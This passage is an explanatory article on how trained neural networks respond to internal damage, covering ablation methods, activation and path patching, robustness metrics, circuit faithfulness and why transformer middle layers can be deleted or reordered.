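# How trained neural networks respond to internal damage and disturbance, and which behaviours stay stable

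## What it means to disturb a network from the inside

An artificial neural network is a program that computes an output from an input through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, adjusts the numbers that govern this arithmetic, called parameters. There are often billions of them, and the procedure adjusts them until the network labels images or continues text well. The network's designers cannot tell from these numbers which of its parts a given behaviour needs. One way to find out is to change something inside the trained network, keep the input the same, and measure how the output changes. Most of the evidence from such experiments comes from image classifiers and from open language models of up to about 70 billion parameters, so it can be applied to the largest commercial systems only with some caution.

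The method comes from biology. Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018), in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, trace it to neuroscience, where experimenters have removed brain tissue for over two hundred years to learn its function. Geneticists do something similar when they knock out a gene and study the resulting animal. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) takes the comparison back to humans, matching the errors of damaged models to those of people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain injury.

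### The parts of a network

The plainest design is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a stack of layers in which each layer takes the whole output of the layer before it. A layer multiplies its input list x by a table of weights W, adds a second list b, and passes every number in the result through a simple function σ, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero:

a = σ(Wx + b)

The list a holds the layer's activations, and a neuron is one position in that list. The weights are fixed by training and stay the same for every input, whereas activations exist only while the network runs and vary with the input.

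Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, hundreds long in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens next as a running sum, which they call the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block. Each block takes the current sum as its input and adds its own output to it. After three layers, the stream at one token is

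h₃ = h₀ + A₁ + M₁ + A₂ + M₂ + A₃ + M₃

where h₀ is the starting list and A and M are the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in each layer. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) A last step turns the final sum into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities are the model's prediction of the next token.

The MLP blocks process each token position separately, and only attention moves information between positions. An attention block has several heads that run in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the current position and every earlier one, uses them to average what it extracts from the streams there, and adds a transformed version of that average to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues show that the usual formula, which stacks the results of all heads and multiplies them by one matrix, equals a sum with one term per head. An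 MLP block's output similarly splits into one term per neuron, plus a constant. The stream is therefore a sum of many small contributions, and an experimenter can disturb any one of them. For this reason, *Weight Patching* (2026) takes heads and MLP neurons as its units and intervenes on them through either their activations or their weights.

Suppose an experimenter removes M₁. Its term disappears from the sum, and the values of A₂, M₂, A₃ and M₃ also shift because M₁ was part of their input. The final stream therefore differs from the original by the missing term plus all of these later shifts. This is an internal dependency, meaning that one part of a network, or its output, changes when another part changes. Every block in a transformer could in principle depend on every earlier block, and experiments are needed to learn which dependencies are strong enough to matter. Removing a whole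 layer from a transformer still leaves a sum of the remaining terms, whereas removing the first layer of a plain MLP leaves the second with no input.

A perturbation is a deliberate change to a trained network's weights, connections or activations. An ablation is a perturbation that removes a part's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or by replacing it with an average, an option listed in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). Steering is a perturbation that adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs, to change its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a direction that moves a language model towards or away from refusing a request. Researchers look for such directions partly because single neurons are hard to interpret. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), each neuron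 in an MLP tends to fire for unrelated inputs. A common remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few feature directions, each of which ideally stands for one property of the input.

### Altered inputs and retraining are different problems

Most research on robustness changes the input and leaves the network alone. The input may contain a typo, be a darker photograph, or be an adversarial example, which someone has altered slightly to make the network get it wrong. An attacker can also tamper with the training data, which changes the network itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a defence against one of these attacks need not protect against the other, and there is no reason to expect either defence to help against internal damage. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*,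 likewise treat robustness to corrupted weights as separate from, though closely related to, doing well on new data. They are interested because future low-power hardware may need networks that tolerate such corruption.

The line between input and interior is not perfectly clean. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) proposes that for a small shift δ of an input x there should be a change Δ to the weights θ that gives the same output:

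f(x + δ; θ) = f(x; θ + Δ)

If so, training that makes a network robust to one kind of change might help with the other. But the equation concerns only one input, while a weight change affects them all. The Δ that reproduces the effect of a typo in one sentence may have a quite different effect on the next.

Retraining is different again. Fine-tuning, which means further training on new examples, also changes the weights, but it picks the changes that improve performance on those examples. A perturbation comes with no such correction. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) identifies small groups of neurons whose removal cripples a language model, and finds the same neurons in the same places after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model can therefore come through retraining in good order and be just as easy to break. (Some studies retrain a network after damaging it. They measure how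 well it relearns, not what it could do without the missing part.)

### Robust to what, and by which measure

A claim that a network is robust is incomplete unless it specifies the perturbation, its size, the behaviour being measured, and the inputs. It also needs a tolerance, meaning how much the behaviour can change and still count as stable. The choice of tolerance depends on what the network is for.

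*On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman, 2017), an early study of image classifiers, shows that the effect of damage depends on which layer is damaged and how the damage is distributed. It tested AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The intact network had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of images. Setting half of the weights leading into the first layer to zero, at random, reduced this to 26.9%. Doing the same to any one of the last three convolutional layers (layers that apply small filters across the whole image) left it at 70.8% or more. In almost every comparison, disabling whole units lowered accuracy more than deleting the same number of weights scattered across the layer.

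The size of the damage can also change which of two networks performs better. Jacobson and colleagues compared two training methods meant to produce damage-tolerant weights. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains against the worst small change to the weights, gave better results than training under random noise when the later corruption was small, but did poorly when it was large. The effect of damage also depends on the inputs. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) rounded language models' weights and activations to 4 bits, then gave the models two multiple-choice tests. On MMLU, a fairly hard exam across many subjects, 8–16% of answers switched between right and wrong, compared with 3–6% on PIQA, an easier test of everyday physical reasoning.

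The remaining choice is how to measure behaviour, and it can reverse the conclusion. In an invented example, a network answers four yes-or-no questions. The upper rows of the table show the probability it assigns to the correct answer when it is intact, when only unit A is removed, and when only unit B is removed. The network chooses the option with a probability above one half.

| | Intact | Without A | Without B |
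|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Question 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Question 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Question 4 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Top-1 agreement with the intact network | – | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Perplexity | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.91 |
| KL divergence from the intact network | – | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The network is robust to both removals when measured by accuracy. When measured by top-1 agreement, it is fragile to removing A but perfectly robust to removing B. Perplexity gives the opposite result to top-1 agreement.

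Task accuracy is the share of correct answers, so it does not show changes that cancel out. Without A, the network gets question 2 wrong and question 3 right, and the total stays the same. Dutta and colleagues tested six ways of storing a language model's numbers at lower precision, on seven tasks. Accuracy moved by at most 2%, yet up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. Many wrong answers became right, even though only one of the three other options in a four-option question is correct. Wrong answers change more easily because they tend to be close calls. For the largest Llama 2 chat model on MMLU, the gap in probability between the two leading options averaged 0.758 when the answer was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Under one form of 4-bit rounding, the model changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

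Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct tokens. For a text of T tokens, that mean is the T-th root of the product of the T probabilities. The lowest possible perplexity is 1. When damage raises perplexity from 10 to 1,000, the mean probability of the correct token has fallen from 0.1 to 0.001. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,000.

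A geometric mean does not show how the damage is distributed. A perplexity of 1,000 can mean that every correct token got a probability of 0.001, or that half of them still got 0.1 and the other half 0.00001. Gains and losses can also cancel, as they do without A. Dutta and colleagues note that adding symmetric noise to the log probabilities leaves perplexity unchanged, while the model's text gets worse as the noise grows. They add that real compression may not act like such noise.

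Perplexity can improve even as a model's text moves further from what it would have written undisturbed. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a case of this in *How Perturbations Propagate*, though they damaged the input rather than the network. They replaced random characters in text given to GPT-2, an older language model. When they raised the share of replaced characters from 30% to 50%, the distance between the model's continuation and the one it had written for clean text rose from 0.883 to 0.932, on a scale that ends at 1. The average negative log-likelihood, the logarithm of perplexity, fell from 7.21 to 6.73.

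Accuracy and perplexity compare a model's predictions with the correct answers, while top-1 agreement and KL divergence need only the predictions of the damaged and intact models. Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first. It misses any loss of confidence that leaves the top token unchanged. For example, removing B leaves the invented network close to guessing, but agreement is still perfect. Experimenters also usually compute top-1 agreement by giving both models the same preceding text, so it doesn't measure how one changed word leads to others when the damaged model writes on its own.

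KL divergence takes in the whole distribution. With p(v) for the probability that the intact model gives to token v, and q(v) for the damaged model's, its value at one position is

KL = Σ p(v) · ln( p(v) / q(v) )

summed over the vocabulary. For question 2 without A this gives 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.6), or about 0.08. The value for question 3 is the same, the other two questions contribute nothing, and the average over all four is 0.04. The removal of B has a KL almost four times as large and changes no answer.

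In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) measured how well KL predicts changed answers in 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models. The share of changed top tokens grew roughly with the square root of KL, because a small disturbance of size ε moves the gap between the two leading tokens in proportion to ε, while KL grows with ε². For one model on one body of text, ranking copies by KL put only 0.2% of pairs in the wrong order, so the reversal between A and B should be rare there. Across different models and texts, the figure was 10.8%. On mathematics problems, a few uncertain tokens account for most of the KL, so the same average KL means fewer changed tokens than on ordinary prose. Felicio expects the square-root pattern when a perturbation affects the output like random noise. Removing whole layers departs from that pattern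 somewhat, and ablating one chosen part might depart from it further.

A model's distance from its intact version also does not measure whether the change harmed it. Felicio compared two ways of pruning, or deleting weights from, Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, on grade-school mathematics problems. Both versions had a KL of 0.10 from the intact model and nearly the same share of changed tokens. Deleting the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda, which also takes the size of the activations into account, raised it by 4.8 points.

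## What removing a part does and does not show

An experimenter who ablates part of a network has to replace its output with some value, because the later layers need an input of the right length. Different values can give very different results for the same part. Even a clear result does not establish what the part does in the intact network, since one part can take over another's function or cancel its effect.

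### What to put in the part's place

Zero ablation sets the part's activations to zero. In a transformer this deletes the part's term from the residual stream, so the experiment measures what the rest of the network does when the part adds nothing. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. Suppose a neuron's activation a lies between 4 and 6 on every training input, and a neuron in the next layer computes σ(3 − a), where σ turns negative numbers into zero. The later neuron outputs zero on all of those inputs. Setting a to zero makes it output 3, a signal that the layers after it never received in training, so their response may be nonsense. The network's output can then get worse even if varying a between 4 and 6 makes no difference to it.

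Mean ablation replaces the part's activation with its average over a chosen set of inputs. In the example, a becomes 5 and the later neuron stays inactive. The replacement removes variation across the set but keeps what is constant, so the experiment measures how much the behaviour depends on the part's response to the particular input. But the part may never take its average value. For example, a neuron that is near −1 on half of the inputs and near 1 on the other half has a mean of 0.

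Resample ablation replaces the part's activation with its activation from a run on another input, often a random one. This tests whether the output depends on the part having the right activation for the current input. The part does take the new value on some input, but that value may not fit with what the other parts are computing.

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", an example from Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024). The experimenter saves the model's activations on the Louvre prompt, then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt with one part's activation replaced by the saved one, and measures how far the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris. Repeating this for each part shows which parts carry the information that differs between the prompts. It does not find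 parts that handle what the prompts share, such as the fact that both are in English.

Patching can work in either direction. Noising copies activations from a corrupted prompt into a run on the clean prompt, and shows which parts the behaviour depends on. Denoising copies clean activations into a corrupted run, and shows which parts are enough to restore the behaviour.

Every replacement can do harm in two ways, which Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that the part carried about the input. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or produces a conflict with what other parts are computing. To reduce spoofing, they replace the part's activation with the single constant that does the least damage:

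a* = the value of a that minimises the average over x of L( M(x; a), M(x) )

Here M(x) is the intact model's output, M(x; a) is its output when the part always has the value a, and L measures the difference between them. No replacement that ignores the input can give a lower average L than the best constant, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants. Optimal ablation therefore estimates how well the model could do if the part gave it no information about the particular input.

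Li and Janson tested this on a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", GPT-2 small continues with "John". They ablated each attention head and MLP block in turn. For the median part, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage under zero ablation thus came from the inserted value rather than the missing information. However, the constant used in optimal ablation is fitted to one task, so it can still supply whatever the part contributes equally to every prompt in that task, such as raising the probability of names in general.

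Finding the best constant takes a separate optimisation for each part. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) proposed peak ablation, which needs less computation and sets a neuron to its most common activation. They sort the neuron's activations on a dataset into narrow bins and use the midpoint of the fullest bin. The idea is that a neuron has a default value and departs from it when it detects something relevant. They compared ablation methods on three language models and an image classifier (ViT), ablating randomly chosen attention neurons, which are the numbers that attention heads compute before their final matrix. The table gives the percentage of top predictions that were correct with half of these neurons ablated.

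| | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large | ViT Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 55.1 | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Peak | 44.5 | 51.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Resampling | 26.0–29.9 | 17.9–27.0 | 16.1–24.8 | 39.3 |

Peak ablation did slightly better than mean or zero ablation in the language models, but some of the gaps are smaller than the variation between random selections. At 90% ablation the order reversed in RoBERTa, with 11.2% for zero and 6.4% for peak. Pochinkov and colleagues found that most of these neurons have activations spread evenly around zero, so the peak, mean and zero values are nearly the same. The choice might matter more for neurons in MLP blocks, which pass through a function that favours positive values. The poor results for resampling are weak evidence about activation patching, because the replacement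 values came from random characters, random tokens, unrelated generated text or random pixels rather than a closely matched prompt.

### Direct and total effects

The total effect of removing a block such as M₁ is the whole change in the output, including any change caused by later blocks responding differently. The direct effect is the change that would result if M₁'s term were removed from the final sum while every later block kept its original value.

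Suppose M₁ adds 2 points to the score from which the model computes the correct token's probability, and the later block A₂ adds 1 more point in response to M₁'s output. The direct effect of removing M₁ is a loss of 2 points, and the total effect is a loss of 3 because A₂ no longer adds its point. If A₂ instead added 1.5 extra points when M₁ was missing, the direct effect would still be a loss of 2 points, but the total loss would be only 0.5. The second case is an example of self-repair, in which later parts offset some of the damage.

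An ordinary ablation measures a part's total effect on the output, through all routes. To find out which route an effect takes, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching, which changes what one chosen later part receives and leaves every other part's input alone. They describe two arrangements that ordinary patching cannot distinguish. In one, part A influences the output only through part B. In the other, A influences the output directly, while B receives A's signal and strengthens or weakens it. Path patching can distinguish them because only the second has a direct path from A to the output.

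### Two inferences that can fail

A common conclusion from an ablation is that removal changes nothing, so the part is not used. Written out, the argument is:

1. Removing the part leaves the behaviour unchanged.
2. If the intact network used the part for this behaviour, removing it would change the behaviour.
3. Therefore the intact network does not use the part for this behaviour.

A network can use a part whose removal changes nothing. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, found an example of this in a network small enough to examine completely. It had 19 neurons and 51 connections, and an evolutionary algorithm had shaped it to play the arcade game Space Invaders. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human. Fakhar and Hilgetag disabled each neuron and connection in turn, and the damaged network played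 16 games in each of 512 trials.

Removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections did almost no harm, but cutting only one of them, a loop from neuron 0 to itself, did more damage than any other single lesion. Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". Input neuron −4 drives it, and the loop holds its activity down. When the loop is cut, neuron 0 overrides the other outputs and the player stands still until it is shot. Removing the whole neuron prevents this, so the network keeps playing. The intact network therefore depended on neuron 0 limiting its own activity, even though removing the neuron made it look irrelevant.

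The opposite conclusion is that removal destroys the behaviour, so the part performs it. It needs one more premise:

1. Removing the part destroys the behaviour.
2. If removing a part destroys a behaviour, the behaviour needs that part.
3. A part that a behaviour needs is the part that performs it.
4. Therefore the part performs the behaviour.

Removing a part can ruin a behaviour even when the network doesn't need that part, as the loop on neuron 0 shows. Cutting the loop ruined the network's play, but also cutting the connection from neuron −4 to neuron 0 restored it. The network could play without the loop as long as neuron 0 stayed quiet. Neuroscientists have seen the same pattern in animals, where a second lesion can undo a deficit caused by the first, and call it the Sprague effect. A behaviour can also break down because of the replacement value, as in the example of the neuron whose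 value normally lies between 4 and 6.

Even when a behaviour does need a part, the part may do something much more general. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed this with a machine whose workings engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, of an early Atari games console, with its 3,510 transistors. They disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall far enough to draw the first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, 186 stopped exactly one, and 1,565 stopped none. (These published counts add up to one more than the total.)

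None of the 186 transistors is specific to Donkey Kong, though the argument above would imply that some are. The transistors make up general components such as circuits for adding numbers, and whether a game fails depends on which components it uses while starting. Jonas and Kording call the result "grossly misleading", but they do not blame it on lesions alone. They argue that the lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. They also chose a replacement value when they disabled each transistor by forcing it to stay on. Forcing it to stay off might stop different games.

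### When two parts share a job

Suppose a behaviour depends on two parts, A and B, and performance is 1 when the behaviour works and 0 when it fails. In an OR arrangement either part is enough, while in an AND arrangement the behaviour needs both.

| | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 1 |
| Without A | 1 | 0 |
| Without B | 1 | 0 |
| Without both | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
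| Shapley value of B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 |

In the OR arrangement, removing either part alone has no effect, so an experimenter who removed one part at a time would conclude that neither matters. The loss appears only when both are removed. In the AND arrangement, removing either part destroys the behaviour, so each part seems to be responsible for all of it.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings fairly among its members. Imagine starting with both parts missing and adding them back in some order. A part's Shapley value is the amount by which its return raises performance, averaged over all possible orders. With v for performance when only the listed parts are present, the value for A is

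φ(A) = ½ · [ v(A) − v(none) ] + ½ · [ v(A, B) − v(B) ]

For OR this gives ½ · (1 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 1) = 0.5. For AND it gives ½ · (0 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 0) = 0.5. By symmetry, B also gets 0.5 in both cases.

Unlike the effects of single ablations, Shapley values always add up to the total performance to be explained, here 1. The single-ablation effects add up to 0 in the OR case and 2 in the AND case. But the Shapley values are the same in both cases, even though the two respond to damage in opposite ways, so a value of 0.5 does not predict what happens when A alone fails. The interaction in the last row, v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none), does distinguish the cases. It is negative when parts duplicate each other and positive when they depend on each other.

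Fakhar and Hilgetag computed both measures for their game-playing network. Its 51 connections allow 2⁵¹ combinations of lesions, over two thousand trillion, so they averaged over 1,000 random orders of removal. Neuron 0, which had seemed irrelevant, now ranked as the most important neuron. The connection from neuron −4 to neuron 0 had a negative value, meaning that removing it improved play on average. It also had the strongest positive interaction with the loop.

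Fakhar and Hilgetag also found that the single lesions that hurt play most tended to be those that most changed the correlations between neurons' activities. The Shapley values showed no such relation. An experimenter relying on single lesions could therefore see the two measures agree and wrongly conclude that a misleading ranking of neurons was correct. Fakhar and Hilgetag caution that a Shapley value does not show what a part computes. It also averages over networks with many missing parts, whose behaviour may be a poor guide to that of the intact network.

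The direction of activation patching matters for similar reasons. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, noising one part at a time detects both members of an AND pair and neither member of an OR pair. Denoising does the reverse, because restoring one member is enough for an OR pair but not for an AND pair. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) applies this to programs that search for important parts automatically. With noising, a program that removes parts one by one finds only one member of an OR pair, because after discarding the other without loss it must keep the one that remains. A program that estimates each part's effect separately, by a linear approximation, finds neither. With denoising, these problems affect AND pairs instead.

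### How far circuit findings depend on the method

Researchers often use ablation to look for a circuit, a small set of parts and connections that accounts for a model's behaviour on one task. They test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scores the result with a common measure called faithfulness:

faithfulness = ( m(circuit) − m(none) ) / ( m(model) − m(none) )

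where m is average performance, m(circuit) is the performance with everything outside the circuit ablated, and m(none) is the performance with everything ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1. A second measure, completeness, replaces m(circuit) with the performance when only the circuit is ablated, and should be 0. The OR example shows why both are necessary. Part A alone has a perfect faithfulness of 1, but its completeness score is also 1, because B carries on without it.

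Both scores depend on how the experimenter ablates. The best-known circuit handles indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, and its discoverers reported that it recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. They had used mean ablation on whole parts, at particular token positions. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes. Ablating individual connections instead of whole parts raised the median score well above 100%. Scores were lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and lower when ablating at every position than at particular ones. Some combinations brought the score below zero, meaning that the circuit scored the wrong name higher than the right one. Scores also varied widely from prompt to prompt, so a circuit with a good average could still fail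 to match the model on many prompts.

The correct circuit for a task can depend on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny transformers that a compiler had built from written programs, so they knew how each one worked. One program reports what share of the characters so far are the letter x, and one of its connections carries only information about each character's position. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs to the circuit under that method. Resampling takes the values from another input, which supplies the same positions, so the network runs equally well without the original connection. Three automatic search methods had seemed to make errors when researchers judged them against the zero-ablation circuit, but all three could recover the resampling circuit perfectly. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation is part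 of the definition of the task. For indirect object identification, they suggest zero ablation to find a circuit that includes the decision to produce a name at all, and mean ablation to find one that only picks which name.

Li and Janson measured how much a circuit's apparent match to the full model depends on the ablation method. They searched for circuits of 1,000 connections for the same task and measured each one's KL divergence from the full model. With optimal ablation of everything outside the circuit, the divergence was 32% lower than with activations from matched prompts, 62% lower than with the mean and 88% lower than with resampling. The method also affected how circuits that people had worked out by hand compared with automatically found ones. Under the other methods, automatically found circuits with fewer connections had a divergence 70–85% lower than the handmade ones. Under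 optimal ablation, the best circuits of equal size had a divergence only 29% and 42% lower on the two tasks studied.

More recent work finds similar dependence in other models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether a circuit extracted from one group of inputs works better on that group than on others, which would suggest that models use specialised circuits. With resampling, the advantage was small but statistically significant in every model (p ≤ 0.028). With mean ablation it was significant in none, and with zero ablation it vanished, changing sign in two models. The paper attributes the advantage to the resampled activations rather than to specialisation. The mean-ablation result is weaker evidence than it looks, because in the larger models the shared circuit used as the baseline had almost no accuracy left. Accuracy also depended on the unit of ablation. In models with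 410 million parameters or more, zero ablation of whole sources left accuracy at 35–90%, while zero ablation of individual connections left it at 0.5% or less.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports an equally sharp contrast for circuits that complete the documentation of Python functions. The experimenters had defined these circuits using activations from altered prompts. When they switched to mean ablation, the circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B had zero accuracy, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 0.92. Circuits seem to be more sensitive to the ablation method when more of the network is ablated, and those that withstood several methods generally kept most of the network's connections. This is a problem for researchers, who most want to find small circuits because they are the easiest to understand.

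A circuit that passes one test may fail a stricter one. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studied models trained with most of their weights at zero, and validated circuits in them by mean ablation. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies that the swap should not matter. It was much harder to satisfy, even when the experimenters applied only one of its two conditions. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures how results depend on the method by testing the same sets of attention heads under removal and under patching in two directions.

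Some findings hold whichever replacement is used. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had picked up off-by-one addition from examples such as 1 + 1 = 3. Ablating a certain group of attention heads reduced its accuracy at off-by-one addition to 0% and raised its accuracy at normal addition to 100%, whether the experimenters substituted zeros, means or activations from a matched prompt. This is better evidence than a general collapse would be, because a model that does normal addition correctly is unlikely to be disrupted by nonsensical activations.

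The choice of which parts to remove together can matter more than the value that replaces them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for backup heads in GPT-2 small, which take over when the main heads for indirect object identification are missing. It scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random backup head above a random other head, so guessing scores 0.5. Ablating one head at a time scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on whether the replacement was zero, the mean, a resampled activation or random noise. Measuring each head's effect with the main heads already ablated scored between 0.94 and 0.97 across the same four replacements.

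## Why whole middle layers can be removed or reordered

A large language model can often still work after losing a layer, even though a single layer can hold hundreds of millions of weights. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024, revised 2025), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark tested four GPT-2 models and four from Pythia, a family of open models made for research. The models had 12 to 48 layers and up to 6.9 billion parameters. In one experiment, the researchers deleted each layer in turn, so the residual stream passed unchanged from the layer before to the layer after. In another, they swapped each pair of neighbouring layers in turn, so the layers ran in an order such as 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. They ran every altered model on a million tokens of varied text, without retraining.

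The altered models kept 72–95% of the intact models' top-1 predictions, and models with more layers generally kept more. This range evidently excludes changes to the first layer, because deleting or moving that layer was catastrophic and made the model spread its probability thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar harm in Pythia but little in GPT-2. Even with 95% agreement, an altered model can write very different text. If each token had an independent 5% chance of changing, fewer than 1% of 100-token passages would come out the same.

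Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. The residual stream suggests why. Let h be the stream as it reaches two neighbouring layers, f and g:

- normal order: h + f(h) + g(h + f(h))
- swapped: h + g(h) + f(h + g(h))
- f deleted: h + g(h)

After layers f and g are swapped, the network still adds both updates, but each layer receives a different input. Suppose each update is a tenth the size of the stream, and shifting a layer's input by a tenth changes its update by about a tenth. Deleting f then changes the stream by about a tenth, while swapping f and g changes it by only about a hundredth. The second assumption would fail if g depended on exactly what f had just added.

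### The path argument

The usual explanation for this robustness comes from image classifiers. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied residual networks, whose blocks add their outputs to a running sum as transformer layers do. For two blocks the sum is

h₂ = h₀ + f₁(h₀) + f₂(h₀ + f₁(h₀))

In a network with two blocks, the input can reach the output by skipping both, by going through f₁ alone, through f₂ alone, or through f₁ and then f₂. Each further block doubles the number of paths, because every existing path can either enter it or skip it. A network of n blocks therefore has 2ⁿ paths, and deleting one block leaves the half that skip it. Deleting one of 24 blocks, for example, reduces the number of paths from 16,777,216 to 8,388,608. A network without skip connections has only one path, and deleting any layer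 breaks that path.

Veit and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Deleting any layer of a 15-layer VGG network, which has no skip connections, reduced its accuracy to chance. They then deleted single blocks from a residual network with 54 blocks and 110 layers. Only deleting the blocks that shrink the image had a noticeable effect, and that effect was modest. Error rose gradually as they shuffled the blocks more. They concluded that the residual network behaves like an ensemble, a group of separate networks whose predictions are averaged, though they noted that it is not strictly one.

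Deletion removes long paths much faster than short ones. If d of n blocks are missing, the share of paths through exactly x blocks that survives is

C(n − d, x) / C(n, x)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks out of n. For the 54-block network this gives:

| Blocks on the path | 1 block deleted | 10 deleted | 20 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 34% | 9% |
| 17 | 69% | 1.5% | 0.005% |
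| 27 | 50% | 0.04% | almost none |

Most paths go through about 27 blocks, but Veit and colleagues found that almost all of the training signal came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. They also trained a network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, which kept most paths short, and its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training. Deleting ten blocks from a trained network roughly tripled its error to around 20%, still far below the 90% expected from guessing. Deleting twenty did severe damage.

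In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) repeated the deletion experiment on a transformer, Pythia 6.9B. They removed each of its 32 layers in turn and found that only the first was crucial. Removing any other layer barely raised perplexity. As with the invented network that lost unit A, many predictions could have changed even though perplexity stayed stable.

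### Why counting paths is not enough

The number of remaining paths cannot explain the results alone. Each layer lies on exactly half of the paths, so deleting any one layer leaves the same number, yet deleting the first layer ruins the model and deleting the twelfth barely affects it.

The paths also depend on each other. A path that skips f₁ and enters f₂ is still affected by f₁, because f₂ works on the sum of everything before it. For example, suppose the stream is a single number with h₀ = 1, f₁ always adds 2, and f₂(h) = 100 · σ(2 − h), where σ turns negative numbers into zero. In the intact network, f₂ receives 3 and adds nothing, so the output is 3. Without f₁, f₂ receives 1 and adds 100, so the output is 101, even though two of the four paths are intact. Skip connections make it possible for a network to keep working after a layer is deleted, but the later layers must also work on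 the altered input.

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, raised this objection and proposed an answer. In their view, a group of successive blocks does not build a new description of the image at each step. The first block makes a rough estimate of a set of features and the others refine it. If A is the value that a feature is approaching and aₖ is its estimate after block k, then across many images

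average of (aₖ − A) = 0

The estimate of the features is right on average after every block, and later blocks only make it more precise. If one block is removed, the next receives a slightly rougher estimate of the same features, which it can still use. Blocks that shrink the image matter more because a new group of features begins there. In a 50-layer residual network, Greff and colleagues found that the average error stayed near zero in the first three groups of blocks, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. The fourth group, which has only three blocks, systematically underestimated its features.

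Belrose and colleagues looked for similar refinement in Pythia 6.9B. If every update is small, the final loss (a measure of how wrong the prediction is) can be approximated by adding up the effects of the separate layers:

final loss ≈ loss at layer i + Σ Fⱼ · gⱼ

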